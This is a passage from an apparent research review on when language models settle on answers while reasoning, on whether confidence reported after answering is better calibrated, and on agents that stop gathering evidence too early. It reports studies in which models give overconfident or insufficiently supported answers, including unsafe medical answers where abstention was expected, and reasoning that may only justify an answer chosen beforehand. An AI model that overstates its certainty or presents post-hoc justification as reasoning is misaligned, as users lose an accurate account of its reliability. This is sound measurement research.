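The task probably has the most influence on when a model settles on its answer. Using the same method and model for both tasks, Datta and colleagues found that the answer never changed in 98% of tool choices but in only 19% of mathematics problems. When the prompt contains everything needed and the model only has to recognize the best option, it can often do so at once, whereas a long calculation produces its result at the end. The forecasters' task was closer to recognizing an option, because they already had the articles and couldn't get new ones by reasoning.

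Studies that read the answer from activations, without interrupting the model, disagree in a similar way. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that simple probes could predict the final answer before the reasoning started, and that pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used tasks such as deciding whether a count is odd or even, or whether a path through a graph forms a cycle. In these tasks, the precise answer became readable only one step before the reasoning ended, once the model had counted everything or followed the whole path. Forcing answers therefore can't fully explain the disagreement between early and late settling.

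Trace length affects the result because most studies report commitment as a share of the trace. A model that settles on its answer at token 300 has committed halfway through if it stops at token 600, but 15% of the way through if it keeps checking until token 2,000. Datta and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B at medium and high reasoning effort, and their results fit this pattern. On mathematics, the share of the trace after the last change of answer was 25% at medium effort and 40% at high effort. On multiple choice, it was 36% and 47%. Much of the extra reasoning therefore came after the answer had settled.

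The answer format also affects how often an early guess matches the final answer. With four options, a blind guess before reasoning will match about a quarter of the time, while a guess at a number will hardly ever match. Two search queries almost never have identical wording, so Datta and colleagues count them as the same answer when a measure of similarity in meaning exceeds 0.9. They also generate each query with some randomness, so a model whose preference hasn't changed can still appear to change its answer.

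The definitions differ most on whether a model's answer must stay correct, as Dalton requires, or only stop changing. Suppose the right sum is 9,422 and a model answers 9,412 at every cut. Datta and colleagues would say that it committed before reasoning, but under Dalton's definition it never commits. Between 16% and 60% of Dalton's traces, depending on the combination of versions, had not reached a stable correct answer by the end, and some of those may have settled early on a wrong one. The difference in definition can't explain all of the delay, though, because when a model starts with the right sum, loses it and recovers it late, commitment comes late under either definition.

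None of these methods can record that the model has no answer yet. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) labels each sentence of a trace as containing no guess, an intermediate guess or the final guess. Under forced answering, a model that always picks C when it has no basis for an answer would look committed to C from the start, but this scheme can label those early sentences as containing no guess.

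The forced-answer results described here come from open models with at most about 32 billion parameters. Larger models can do more of a calculation without writing it down, which might make them settle on an answer earlier, but people also tend to give them harder problems. Datta and colleagues found no consistent trend with size among the models they tried.

### What a stable answer can't prove

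Forcing an answer interrupts a step that the model would otherwise have finished, and Dalton's sums show how misleading an answer taken mid-step can be. Okcu and colleagues found that the forced direction at the last cut always matched the model's actual move. This is a useful check on the method, but only for the end of the trace, where the reasoning is complete and an interruption should do the least harm.

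One way to check the earlier cuts would be to force answers with several wordings, and only at the ends of completed steps. If the estimated commitment point moved a lot, the estimate would depend more on the interruption than on the model. Zhang and colleagues' measure doesn't insert an instruction to answer, but it compares the probabilities of particular phrases, so it still depends on which words count as an answer.

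Researchers can also identify commitment only afterwards. A model that has preferred D for ten sentences may switch at the eleventh, and under the definition it hasn't committed until it is clear that it won't switch. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict during the trace whether the current answer would be the final one. The probe can save many tokens by stopping the model early, but it sometimes does so too soon.

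Even after the answer has settled, the remaining reasoning may still serve as a check. When a person adds up a bill twice and gets the same total, the second count could still have revealed a mistake. A forced-answer sequence shows only that the answer didn't change this time. To find out whether the later reasoning matters, researchers have to alter it.

The few tests that change or supply a model's written reasoning suggest that it can strongly influence the answer. When Okcu and colleagues replaced part of a trace with reasoning from a different decision, the model's forced move followed the transplanted text. Dalton took ten sums that two versions of Olmo both got right without any working and gave them a complete trace that led to a wrong total. One version then repeated the wrong total on all ten sums, and the other on seven. The sample is small and the traces were wrong throughout,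 so the test shows that an early answer can be overturned, but not what happens after commitment in an ordinary trace.

A more direct test would insert the same error at several points before and after the measured commitment point. If the later errors rarely changed the answer, the reasoning after that point would probably be an explanation of a choice already made. If they changed it about as often as the earlier errors did, the answer would have been stable only because nothing in the reasoning had supported a different one.

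## Does delaying the answer or the confidence report improve calibration?

A model that commits to an answer early may use the rest of its reasoning to justify that answer, so a delay might reduce overconfidence. Developers can delay the confidence report by asking for it after the answer instead of before, or delay the answer by having the model reason for longer first. In most tests, confidence reported after the answer is slightly better calibrated than confidence reported before it. Delaying the answer has improved accuracy in some experiments, but those experiments didn't measure calibration, so it is still unclear whether this delay reduces overconfidence.

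### Two different probabilities

Before it answers a question $x$, a model has to estimate the chance that whatever answer it goes on to give will be right:

$$c_{\text{before}} = \Pr(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

Once it has written a reasoning trace $r$ and an answer $\hat{y}$, the estimate concerns that particular answer:

$$c_{\text{after}} = \Pr(\text{correct} \mid x, r, \hat{y})$$

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra on 70% of runs and Sydney on the other 30%. Before it answers, the right confidence is 70%. If it can recognise the mistake once it sees "Sydney", the right confidence afterwards is 100% for Canberra and 0% for Sydney. These average to 70%, and the same holds in general:

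$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{r,\hat{y}}\bigl[\Pr(\text{correct} \mid x, r, \hat{y})\bigr]$$

Both reports in the example are perfectly calibrated. Over many questions like this one, the earlier report would have a Brier score of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.5, while the later one would have a Brier score of 0 and an AUROC of 1. Waiting can therefore greatly improve discrimination even when there is no calibration error.

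The equation also implies that a calibrated model's average confidence over many questions must be the same before and after it answers, although its confidence may rise on one question and fall on another. If the average rises from 70% to 85% between the two reports, at least one of them is miscalibrated, because both concern the same answers.

In many tests the model always picks the most probable token, so the question alone determines the answer. The two reports then differ only in how much the model has computed before each one.

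Delaying the confidence report can also bias it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own, as it may when the report comes after the answer. A later report is better only if the extra evidence outweighs this bias.

### Reports before and after the answer

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked seven models for their confidence before and after solving a problem. Kale first told each model not to solve the problem, but to think briefly about its complexity, the number of steps and how the model might fail, and then give a percentage. The model then solved the problem in a separate request. After answering, it estimated the probability that its answer was correct.

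The tests used 1,800 samples each from factual recall, logic and mathematics. Kale selected them so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. For a strong model, this makes the questions unusually hard, so the model's expected calibration error (ECE) is probably higher than in ordinary use. The comparison between the two confidence reports is less affected because both concern the same questions.

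| Model and domain | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, factual | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, factual | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
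| Five open models, factual | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Five open models, logic | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Five open models, mathematics | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

(The last three rows average the results for the individual models.)

The later report had a lower ECE in 19 of the 21 model-domain pairs and a higher AUROC in 20. The improvement is consistent but usually small, and most of the later reports are still badly calibrated.

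Kale reports the largest gains in mathematics and suggests that long working reveals information that the question alone doesn't. However, most of the gain in discrimination comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79, with a margin of error of about 0.09 on each figure. In the five open models, AUROC rose by 0.03 in mathematics, compared with 0.05 in factual recall. A model may detect a wrong name more easily than an error in its own calculation.

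An early confidence estimate is still useful when a system has to decide whether to search the web or pass the question to a larger model. Estimating confidence after answering takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as much compute as estimating it beforehand. Kale therefore tried to predict the post-answer estimate from the open models' activations before they answered.

The method, future confidence distillation, has two steps. A linear probe first learns to predict from activations recorded after the answer whether that answer is right, which gives an estimate $t_i$ for each question. A second predictor, which sees only the activations from before the answer, then learns to match these estimates by minimizing

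$$\sum_i (\hat{c}_i - t_i)^2$$

The best guess under squared error is the average of $t_i$ given the predictor's inputs. By the equation above, if the probe is calibrated, this average is also the chance, as assessed before answering, that the answer will be right. The method makes this chance easier to learn by replacing right-or-wrong labels with graded ones, which are less noisy. It doesn't give the predictor any information from the future when it is in use.

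On factual questions, the average AUROC was 0.70 for an ordinary probe before the answer, 0.73 for the distilled predictor and 0.76 for the probe after the answer. In mathematics, the figures were 0.63, 0.65 and 0.67. Kale found that the distilled predictor beat an ordinary early probe with only 25 training examples. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the probe that supplied the graded labels was trained on the full training set. The predictors generalized to other question sets in the same domain, but not reliably to other domains.

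### Asking for confidence without an answer

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern on hard questions. In their method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, the model reads ten multiple-choice questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly. In a separate request, it answers the same questions, giving only the letters of its choices.

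They compared this with several other prompts. The closest match is a quiz prompt, in which the model answers ten questions and estimates in the same reply how many it got right. The nine question sets covered physics, chemistry and biology, each at school, college and expert level. The table shows average ECE, with the quiz prompt first in each pair.

| Model | All nine sets | Three expert sets | School and college biology |
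|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.247 → 0.145 | 0.386 → 0.168 | 0.070 → 0.137 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.387 → 0.138 | 0.502 → 0.161 | 0.095 → 0.142 |
| GPT-4o | 0.179 → 0.132 | 0.281 → 0.157 | 0.049 → 0.049 |

(These averages come from the nine separate results. The paper's own column of averages appears to swap Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The 58% reduction that it reports for GPT-4o, compared with ordinary stated confidence, seems to be Claude's, and GPT-4o's is about 43%.)

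Asking for confidence without an answer more than halved the calibration error of Llama and Claude on expert questions, but increased it on easier college biology questions. Llama got 90% of the biology questions right, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.10 of its expected calibration error of 0.171 on them, and the rest must be underconfidence.

Xu and colleagues also found that only GPT-4o's estimates became noticeably more sensitive to difficulty, while those of Llama and Claude stayed fairly flat. For these two models, the method seems to have worked mainly by lowering confidence on all questions, which improves calibration where a model is overconfident and worsens it where it isn't.

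The method also can't show which answers to check, because an estimate of seven out of ten correct doesn't identify the three that are likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues measured calibration but not discrimination. The method can help a user judge whether a model is fit for a kind of task, but not whether to trust a single answer.

### When each order wins

Kale's models improved slightly after answering, while those of Xu and colleagues were often better calibrated when they hadn't answered. One likely reason is that answering produced more evidence in Kale's study. Kale's models worked through each problem and could then review the result. In the quiz prompt, the model wrote only ten letters, which gave it answers to stay consistent with but no working to check.

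That is only a plausible explanation, because the two studies differ in several other ways. Xu and colleagues used older models, asked for one estimate covering ten questions, and took the later estimate in the same reply as the answers. A better test would ask for confidence on the same questions before the answer, after the model's own answer, and after the same answer presented as someone else's. Comparing the last two would show the effect of ownership, and comparing the first and last would show how much the answer helps as evidence.

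*Beyond Calibration*, another study by Kale (2026), repeated the comparison in English and Marathi, an Indian language, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Translating the English questions into Marathi changed ECE by at most about 0.05. The models had much more trouble with questions about local events. Native speakers wrote 201 of these questions from Marathi news reports and marked the answers by hand.

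On the local questions, GPT-5.4's ECE was 0.42 when it reported confidence before answering and 0.29 when it reported afterwards. Claude's was 0.38 and 0.26. Reporting afterwards barely helped either model on ordinary English trivia, so its value seems to depend on how unfamiliar the material is. A model may overestimate its chance of being right about a local fact until it has to produce an answer. Kale warns that the local questions differ from the translated ones in other ways, so the gap may not be due to locality alone.

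The English results include the clearest case of a later report doing worse. On logic puzzles, Claude's ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.47 and its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. Kale suggests that writing out the reasoning can create false certainty. But *Future Confidence Distillation* gives an ECE of only 0.27 for Claude's later report on logic. It also gives 0.38 for GPT-5.4's earlier report on logic, where *Beyond Calibration* gives 0.48. The other English figures in the two papers are almost identical, even though the papers name different question sets, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. Both papers show the fall in Claude's AUROC on logic, but only *Beyond Calibration* shows the rise in its ECE. *Beyond Calibration* capped replies at 450 tokens, so it can't show what happens after pages of reasoning.

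Reporting confidence after answering doesn't eliminate overconfidence in the worst errors either. Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers by type, and for those containing invented facts, average confidence was 84% when reported before answering and 76% when reported afterwards.

When a user needs the answer anyway, the later report is usually the better choice on this evidence, and it requires only one more short request. An early report makes sense for deciding whether to attempt the question, but its AUROC was mostly below 0.7, so a system shouldn't rely on it alone. Developers may not have to choose between the two, since Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, trains a model to give both.

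### Does longer reasoning make wrong answers sound surer?

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that reasoning improves calibration up to a point and then makes it worse. They explain this with a hypothesis lock-in model, in which the language model first picks a provisional answer and then writes reasoning conditioned on it, so each new sentence is likely to support that answer. Finally, the language model states a confidence that depends on how consistently the reasoning supports the answer.

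Suppose a model's provisional answers are right 60% of the time and its reasoning never changes them, so its accuracy stays at 60%. If its average confidence rises from 60% to 95% as it writes more supporting text, its overconfidence grows from zero to 35 percentage points. Under these assumptions, longer reasoning makes calibration worse.

The assumption that reasoning rarely corrects the first answer is the weak point. It fits tasks such as choosing a software tool, but not mathematics, where the small model that Datta and colleagues tested usually changed its answer at least once. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can change their answers partway through.

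One study tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions, such as whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A. It used four prompts to elicit different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap (points) | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 | 0.050 |
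| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 | 0.015 |

The last two columns can't both be right. ECE is the average size of the gaps in the confidence bins, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap. With no reasoning, for example, ECE would have to be at least 0.493, but the paper reports 0.044.

Whichever column is wrong, neither supports the prediction that calibration gets worse with the most reasoning, because the longest reasoning has both the lowest ECE and the smallest gap. From the first row to the last, average confidence rose by 3 points and accuracy by 28, so overconfidence roughly halved. The only result that looks like lock-in is between the second and third rows, where accuracy fell while confidence rose slightly.

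Even that drop may be noise. Only 574 of the study's 1,368 requests produced both an answer and a usable confidence value. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that if the model was more likely to hedge without giving a number when it was unsure, the remaining replies overstate its confidence. They tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, only without reasoning.

They also propose a stopping rule called CABStop. At regular intervals, a program extracts the model's current answer and its stated confidence $\hat{p}_t$. It then estimates the chance that the answer is right, $\hat{\alpha}_t$, for instance by sampling five continuations and counting how many agree. The model stops reasoning when

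$$\hat{p}_t - \hat{\alpha}_t > \delta$$

and they suggest 0.10 as a starting value for $\delta$. They haven't tested the rule, and their own data suggest a problem with it. The average gap was far above 0.10 at every reasoning length, so with accurate estimates the rule would often stop the model at the first check, when more reasoning might still have corrected the answer. It would then return the inflated confidence that had triggered the stop. It would be simpler to let the model continue and report $\hat{\alpha}_t$ instead.

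Hiremath and Hiremath point out that the rule also fails when all five samples agree on the same wrong answer. Stopping based on the strength of the model's preference is no safer. Zhang and colleagues found that such a rule often stopped too early because a strong early preference could still flip.

Other evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. Michael and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested were much better calibrated than the chat models on logic puzzles, but the difference could come from the reasoning models' training rather than their reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues found that their forecasting model's confidence hardly depended on its reasoning. The evidence better supports the conclusion that longer reasoning doesn't reliably fix overconfidence than the much stronger claim that it causes overconfidence.

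### Does settling early lead to mistakes?

Even if extra reasoning doesn't inflate confidence, it may not help when a model has already settled on a wrong answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which one open model was asked one question about whether to walk or drive. The model wrongly chose to walk in 194 of 210 runs. With up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, it was still wrong in 85% to 100% of runs, depending on the prompt. It was wrong every time when the prompt required a structured answer with a slot for the action. We can't tell from a single question how common this problem is.

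*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) gives a broader estimate for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that reasons about images. Across five sets of multiple-choice questions, the model had settled on its wrong option by the middle of its reasoning in 33.8% of its errors. In the rest, the wrong option became the model's top choice and stayed there only in the second half. The sample contains only wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether settling early makes an error more likely.

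Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, compared reasoning traces that settled on an answer early with traces that didn't. They cut each trace at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and forced the model to give several answers at each point. Their "confidence" is the share of these answers that match the final answer, so it measures agreement among samples, not the confidence the model states. They call confidence premature when it rises little over the trace, meaning that the rank correlation between confidence and position is below 0.4.

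Another language model, o3-mini, then looked for logical flaws in each trace, such as a conclusion that contradicts the reasoning before it.

| Question set | Flaws per trace, premature | Flaws per trace, gradual |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

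The difference is large on CSQA, moderate on LSAT and small on the other two. On CSQA, it remains when only correct answers are included. In one CSQA trace, the reasoning favoured option D, but the model finished with A. From the first part of that trace onwards, the model had chosen A at least 92% of the time when forced to answer.

The measure can misclassify traces because it depends on the trend in confidence and not on its level. If agreement fluctuated at random around 30% until the last checkpoint and then jumped to 100%, the correlation would average about 0.25, so the trace would usually count as premature even though the model hadn't been sure before then. Some of the extra flaws may therefore come from traces in which the model was confused throughout. The comparison is also observational, so it can't show that settling early caused the flaws.

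Gai and colleagues went on to train models to become confident gradually. During reinforcement learning, they forced answers at six points in each trace and recorded the share $c$ that were right at each point. They then added a bonus to the trace's score:

$$b = \eta\,(0.5c_{100} + 0.3c_{80} + 0.1c_{60} - 0.1c_{40} - 0.3c_{20} - 0.5c_{0})$$

The subscripts are percentages of the trace, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the bonus. A trace whose forced answers improve steadily from 0% to 100% correct receives a bonus of $0.7\eta$. If the answers are correct at every point, the weights cancel and there is no bonus. The largest possible bonus, $0.9\eta$, goes to a trace whose answers are always wrong at the first three points and always correct at the last three, so the formula rewards a switch in the middle more than gradual improvement.

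On a hard version of Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the bonus raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B from 19.1% to 61.1%. The share of flawed traces fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. The gains were smaller on an easier version of Countdown (2 points) and on science questions (3 to 6 points).

Part of the large gain came from partial credit, since a trace with a wrong final answer could still get a bonus if some of its forced answers were right. When Gai and colleagues applied the bonus only to correct traces, accuracy still rose by 24 points, which is good evidence that discouraging early answers during training can improve accuracy. A model could also get the bonus by becoming worse at answering without reasoning, so it would help to know how accurate the trained models were when forced to answer immediately.

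Gai and colleagues mainly report accuracy and flaws in reasoning. They don't report whether the trained models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, and confidence that rises gradually can still be miscalibrated. A model whose confidence always rises from 10% to 99% would be badly overconfident if it were right only 60% of the time.

The same study also compared three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and found more premature confidence in the larger ones, even before reinforcement learning. This early confidence may be justified where larger models can answer correctly without writing out their reasoning, which they can do on more questions than smaller models.

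Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for early commitment in token probabilities. They averaged a model's uncertainty about each next token over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of a trace, then trained a simple classifier on this average to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. They did the same with the peak uncertainty and with the whole trace.

In "committed failure", the beginning of the trace predicts errors better than the whole trace does, while in "persistent uncertainty" the whole trace predicts them best. The scheme's predictions held in 20 of 23 pairings of model and question set. Its "commitment point" is the length of trace that best predicts errors, whereas Zhang and colleagues use the model's preference among the possible answers to identify when it commits. Later text could weaken the prediction for reasons unrelated to commitment,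 for example because routine sentences dilute an average.

The distinction could still help users decide which kind of confidence to trust. When a model commits early to a wrong approach, agreement among repeated samples is misleading, and token uncertainty within a single trace may give a better warning. The study examined how well errors can be predicted, which is discrimination rather than calibration, and it didn't change when models answered or reported their confidence.

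### Holding back the answer

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so researchers can't postpone its answer without also changing the text that comes before it. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in over many steps, in almost any order. The answer at the end of a response can therefore become final before the reasoning above it does.

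Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, studied this in three such models. One model, LLaDA-8B, fixed its answer before most of the reasoning in 15.9% of its responses to 1,069 school mathematics questions. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised this to 24.5%, so an instruction to reason can make a model fix its answer earlier relative to the reasoning. When the researchers restricted the model to filling positions near the leftmost blank, its accuracy with this prompt rose from 74.3% to 83.2%.

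That restriction changes the order of the whole response, so they designed a narrower test. They turned 640 questions into multiple-choice problems and gave the model 280 blank positions for reasoning and one for the answer. In one condition, they blocked the answer position until about halfway through. In another, they blocked a single reasoning position for the same period, one that the model would normally have filled at almost the same time as the answer. If delaying any position helped equally, the two conditions should have given similar results.

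| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Difference between delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 2.5 points |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 2.2 points |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | 13.9 points |

In all three models, delaying the answer helped more than delaying a reasoning token by the same amount. For Dream-7B, it changed 18.0% of the answers from wrong to right and 3.6% from right to wrong. This experiment gives stronger evidence about timing than the comparisons of early and late traces because it changes the timing directly and has a matched control. It still doesn't prove that only delaying the answer helps, because the researchers matched the reasoning token for timing but not for importance. Delaying another influential token, such as a key number in the calculation, might have helped too.

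The answer format also caused much of the early commitment that the delay corrected. When a position was reserved for the answer, LLaDA-8B normally fixed its answer 2% of the way through the process and Dream-7B less than 1%, compared with 23% and 42% when they wrote freely on harder mathematics problems. A delay may help much less when a model already answers late.

Yeom and colleagues found that delaying the answer did not consistently improve accuracy. On the harder problems, filling the blanks roughly from left to right raised LLaDA-8B's accuracy by 8.1 points when the model had 512 positions, but by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error, when it had 1,024. On two sets of programming tasks, this order made no clear difference, perhaps because a program has no short final answer to delay.

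*Thinking Out of Order* (2026) helps explain why the effect varies. When models were asked to print the answer before the reasoning, ordinary language models became much less accurate, but diffusion models did about as well as before because they tended to fill in uncertain positions, including the answer, later. A diffusion model that already does this has less to gain from an imposed delay. An ordinary model that prints the answer first has no written reasoning to draw on, so its loss of accuracy shows that reasoning helps, not that delay alone does.

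None of these results for diffusion models includes a confidence measurement. Dream-7B's accuracy rose by 14 points, but any overconfidence would have fallen by that much only if its confidence had stayed the same. If the completed chain of reasoning had also raised its confidence by 14 points, the delay would have left overconfidence unchanged. Repeating the test with and without the delay, and recording the model's confidence in each answer, would show how the delay affects overconfidence.

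## Do agents commit before they have enough evidence?

A language-model agent works towards a goal by searching, running code or asking questions, so it can collect more evidence before it decides. Longer reasoning alone gives a model more time but no new information. Some agents commit too early, while others keep searching long after it has stopped helping. Both faults can occur when the decision to stop depends too little on the evidence.

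### When is more evidence worth its cost?

An agent should gather more evidence when the expected improvement in its decision is worth more than the cost. Let $b$ be the probability that its current best answer is right, $S(b)$ the best expected score from stopping now, and $\kappa$ the cost of one more piece of evidence. The value of the agent's position at step $t$ is

$$V_t(b) = \max\bigl\{\,S(b),\; \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(b_{t+1}) \mid b] - \kappa\,\bigr\}$$

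and the agent should stop when the first term is the larger. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) uses an equation of this kind to decide when an agent should stop working alone and escalate a task.

Suppose an agent has to decide which of two components, A or B, caused a fault. At the start, both are equally likely. The scoring is the same as in the earlier abstention example (1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for handing the case to a person), so the threshold for answering is again 75%. The agent has run a test that is right 80% of the time, and the result points to A. It can run one more equally reliable, independent test for 0.1 points. The table compares an agent that correctly puts the probability of A at 80% with one that puts it at 95%.

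| | Estimate of 80% (accurate) | Estimate of 95% (inflated) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score from answering now | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance that the second test also points to A | 68% | 77% |
| Probability of A if it does | 94% | 99% |
| Probability of A if it doesn't | 50% | 83% |
| Expected score with the second test, before its cost | 0.52 | 0.80 |

The accurate agent runs the second test, answers only if both tests agree, and averages 0.42 points after subtracting the test's point penalty. The overconfident agent would still put the probability of A above 75% after a contrary result. Because it would answer A either way, it sees no value in the second test and answers immediately. It actually averages 0.20 points because it skips that test.

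The extra evidence leaves the average probability unchanged at 80%, as with confidence reported before and after an answer. The second test helps by showing which cases the agent should hand over.

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) shows that knowing how good the current evidence is isn't enough to decide whether to continue. The agent also needs to know the penalty for the next step and how much that step is likely to help. If the second test carried a penalty of 0.4 points, even the accurate agent should skip it. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) penalizes delay by multiplying the reward by a discount factor. If the factor is 0.8 and a search would make the model right 90% of the time, searching has an expected reward of 0.72, so the model should search whenever its chance of being right without searching is below 72%.

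Overconfidence can also make an agent continue too long, if it overestimates what the next search will find.

### Committing on too little evidence

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much evidence agents gather about the models they delegate to. In each of 50 rounds, an agent gave an arithmetic question to one of two other models. Model A was right 60% of the time and model B 50%, but the agent saw only how often it had chosen each one and how well each had done. They ran the experiment 30 times each with Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 as the agent.

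All three tended to settle on one model within the first few rounds, in many runs B, and they stopped trying the other too soon. Preferring B isn't always a mistake, because the difference between the models is hard to see. After five questions each, B would have the better record about 26% of the time, and after 25 each, about 20%.

An agent can get stuck with the worse model if it always chooses the one with the better record. Suppose it tries each model once, and A fails and B succeeds, which happens 20% of the time. A's success rate is now 0% and B's can never fall that low, so the agent never tries A again. The researchers compared the agents with upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard algorithm that avoids this by favouring options it has tried less. UCB chose A in most rounds but still tried B occasionally. In larger experiments, agents prompted to balance exploring with using what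 they had learned often did worse than if they had chosen a helper at random.

The delegation experiment didn't record the agents' confidence. They may have been too sure after a few results, or they may just have followed the best record so far.

Premature closure is the medical term for committing to a diagnosis before there is enough information. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models for it. They took 990 multiple-choice questions from two medical sets, MedQA and AfriMed-QA, and removed the correct option from half of the questions. The prompt told the models to abstain if no option was appropriate, and a second "safety" prompt added that they must abstain unless highly confident. They also used 191 queries that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers. The table shows how often each model answered when it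 shouldn't have.

| Model | MedQA | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt | Physicians' queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% | 59% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% | 91% |

The safety prompt reduced these errors in every model. Grok 3 improved the most but also lost accuracy on the questions that had a right answer. The other four models lost only about 1 point on those questions.

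The multiple-choice test measures something slightly different from stopping too soon, because the models couldn't ask for more information and failed by not rejecting four wrong options. Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on this test and best on the physicians' queries, so the two tests don't seem to measure a single tendency to commit.

A third test, on 861 health conversations, comes closer to the stopping problem because some lacked information that a doctor would want. When nothing in such a conversation suggested danger, the models answered without asking for more information in 73% to 96% of cases. When the situation might be urgent, they failed to escalate in 5% to 36%. The 73% to 96% range depends on a strict definition of a premature answer, which could include one that listed several possible causes and recommended a doctor's visit. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall result on this test,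 was also the main judge.

Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, let agents collect evidence over up to 15 turns. The cases came mostly from official investigations of accidents and vehicle defects. The agent then either closed the case with a cause or left it open and named what was missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of the main test cases, but it also closed 17 of the 41 cases that official investigators had left undetermined. GPT-6 Sol, which judged the answers, rated 91% of Gemini's answers as presenting a claim as established when the evidence only suggested it.

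Bi and colleagues then removed the evidence supporting a conclusion and compared the result with removing the same number of other items. If an agent closes cases because of the evidence, it should close far fewer when that evidence is missing, but Gemini's closing rate was only 7 percentage points lower. This is stronger evidence than a count of wrong answers because the researchers changed only the evidence in each case.

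### Has the agent settled, and is it right?

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of commitment inside a model. They ran an agent based on Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required it to search for documents. At each step, they compared the model's activations across the ten runs. They call it representational commitment when these activations are very similar.

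When runs were more similar at the fourth step, they varied less in how many steps they took (correlation −0.35), but not on the hard questions (−0.02). The overall correlation disappeared when the researchers controlled for the retrieved text (0.09), so much of the effect seems to come from runs reading the same documents.

Mehta and Datta distinguish between whether a process has settled and whether its result is correct, since runs can agree on a wrong answer. In their data, average similarity was 0.90 for 62 questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 for 21 it usually got wrong with a consistent answer. They conclude that similarity indicates stability but not correctness.

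That comparison apparently scores answers by a strict text match, which probably marked many right answers wrong because they were worded differently. Under that scoring, accuracy was about 70% and the agent failed 23 questions in every one of its ten runs. A later test with a more lenient match put the same kind of agent at 92%, and at that accuracy it could have failed at most seven or eight questions every time. If so, the two groups would look alike whatever the measure detects. The distinction is still sound, as the earlier walk-or-drive example shows.

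The researchers also told the agent to commit to a strategy after its third step. Its behaviour varied 28% less than it did with a neutral instruction of the same length, but accuracy hardly changed (90.8% and 90.2%). Despite the paper's title, none of these tests shows an agent ignoring evidence that would have corrected it. A direct test would give the agent decisive contrary evidence at different steps and record when it stops changing its answer.

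### Searching on after the evidence has failed

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found that agents were slow to leave a broken search tool, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply committed too early. The researchers gave agents questions, a limit of eight actions and a search tool that could fail by returning irrelevant paragraphs. They asked whether each result was useful on a copy of the conversation, so the question couldn't affect what the agent did next.

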